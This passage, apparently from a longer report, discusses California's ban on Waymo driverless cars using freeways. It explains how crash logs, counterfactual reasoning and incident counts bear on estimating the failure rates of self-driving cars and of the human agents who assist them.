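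On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incursions had continued despite the earlier restriction and fixes. Waymo told ABC News that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but its taxis still run on surface streets.

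To return to the freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The DMV has set no date for a decision. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company is still testing on freeways in the meantime, with trained specialists at the wheel. This safeguard depends on the specialists' attention, as the Tempe crash shows.

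### Causes and failure rates

Investigators with logs can establish the order of events to a fraction of a second. The Tempe report traced each change in how the car's software classified the pedestrian, and the delay before braking. Without the logs, an observer would have known only that the car did not brake and the driver was looking at her phone. Equivalent logs from the freeway incidents would show whether each car sent a query, what an agent saw and answered, and when the car committed to the closed lane.

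Finding a cause also requires judging what would have happened otherwise. The NTSB could make that judgement about an attentive driver in Tempe because it knew the car's distance and speed. It is harder to say what would have happened in Austin if the question had been worded differently, because that would require showing the same images to many agents with both wordings, which an investigation of one incident does not normally include.

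These cases don't show how often cars or people fail. A failure enters the record only if someone notices it, and the chance of that varies widely. On the freeway, Slade happened to be filming. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms, and the school district reports violations by Waymo's cars. A city without such cameras could have just as many violations and report none.

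To work out a rate, we also need to know how often the cars were in similar situations. When Waymo paused its freeway service in May, it said its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That would be about 380,000 encounters over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, when there were 13 known incursions, or about one incursion per 29,000 encounters. But Waymo's figure apparently includes work zones on ordinary streets, while all 13 incursions were on freeways. If 1% of the encounters were on freeways, the rate there would be about one in 290. Waymo also restricted freeway driving for part of that period, which would make the rate higher.

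The 13 incursions are also not independent failures. They happened on only three dates, with five cars on one and seven on another, and every car used the same generation of the system. If several cars met the same closure, a single misreading could explain all of their incursions. Counting each car separately would make the estimate look much more precise than it is.

The Austin case has the same limitation for human error. It shows that a trained agent can give a wrong answer about a school bus in clear weather, but not how often this happens. One wrong answer that winter would be an error rate of 5% if agents had answered 20 such questions, or 0.02% if they had answered 5,000. The earlier calculation put the limit for trusting a single "no" at one error in 401 answers, so 5% would be far too high and 0.02% would be acceptable. To find out which is closer to the actual rate, a regulator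 would need every question the fleet sent about a stopped school bus in that period, with the answers checked against the video, and every case in which a car passed a stopped bus without asking.
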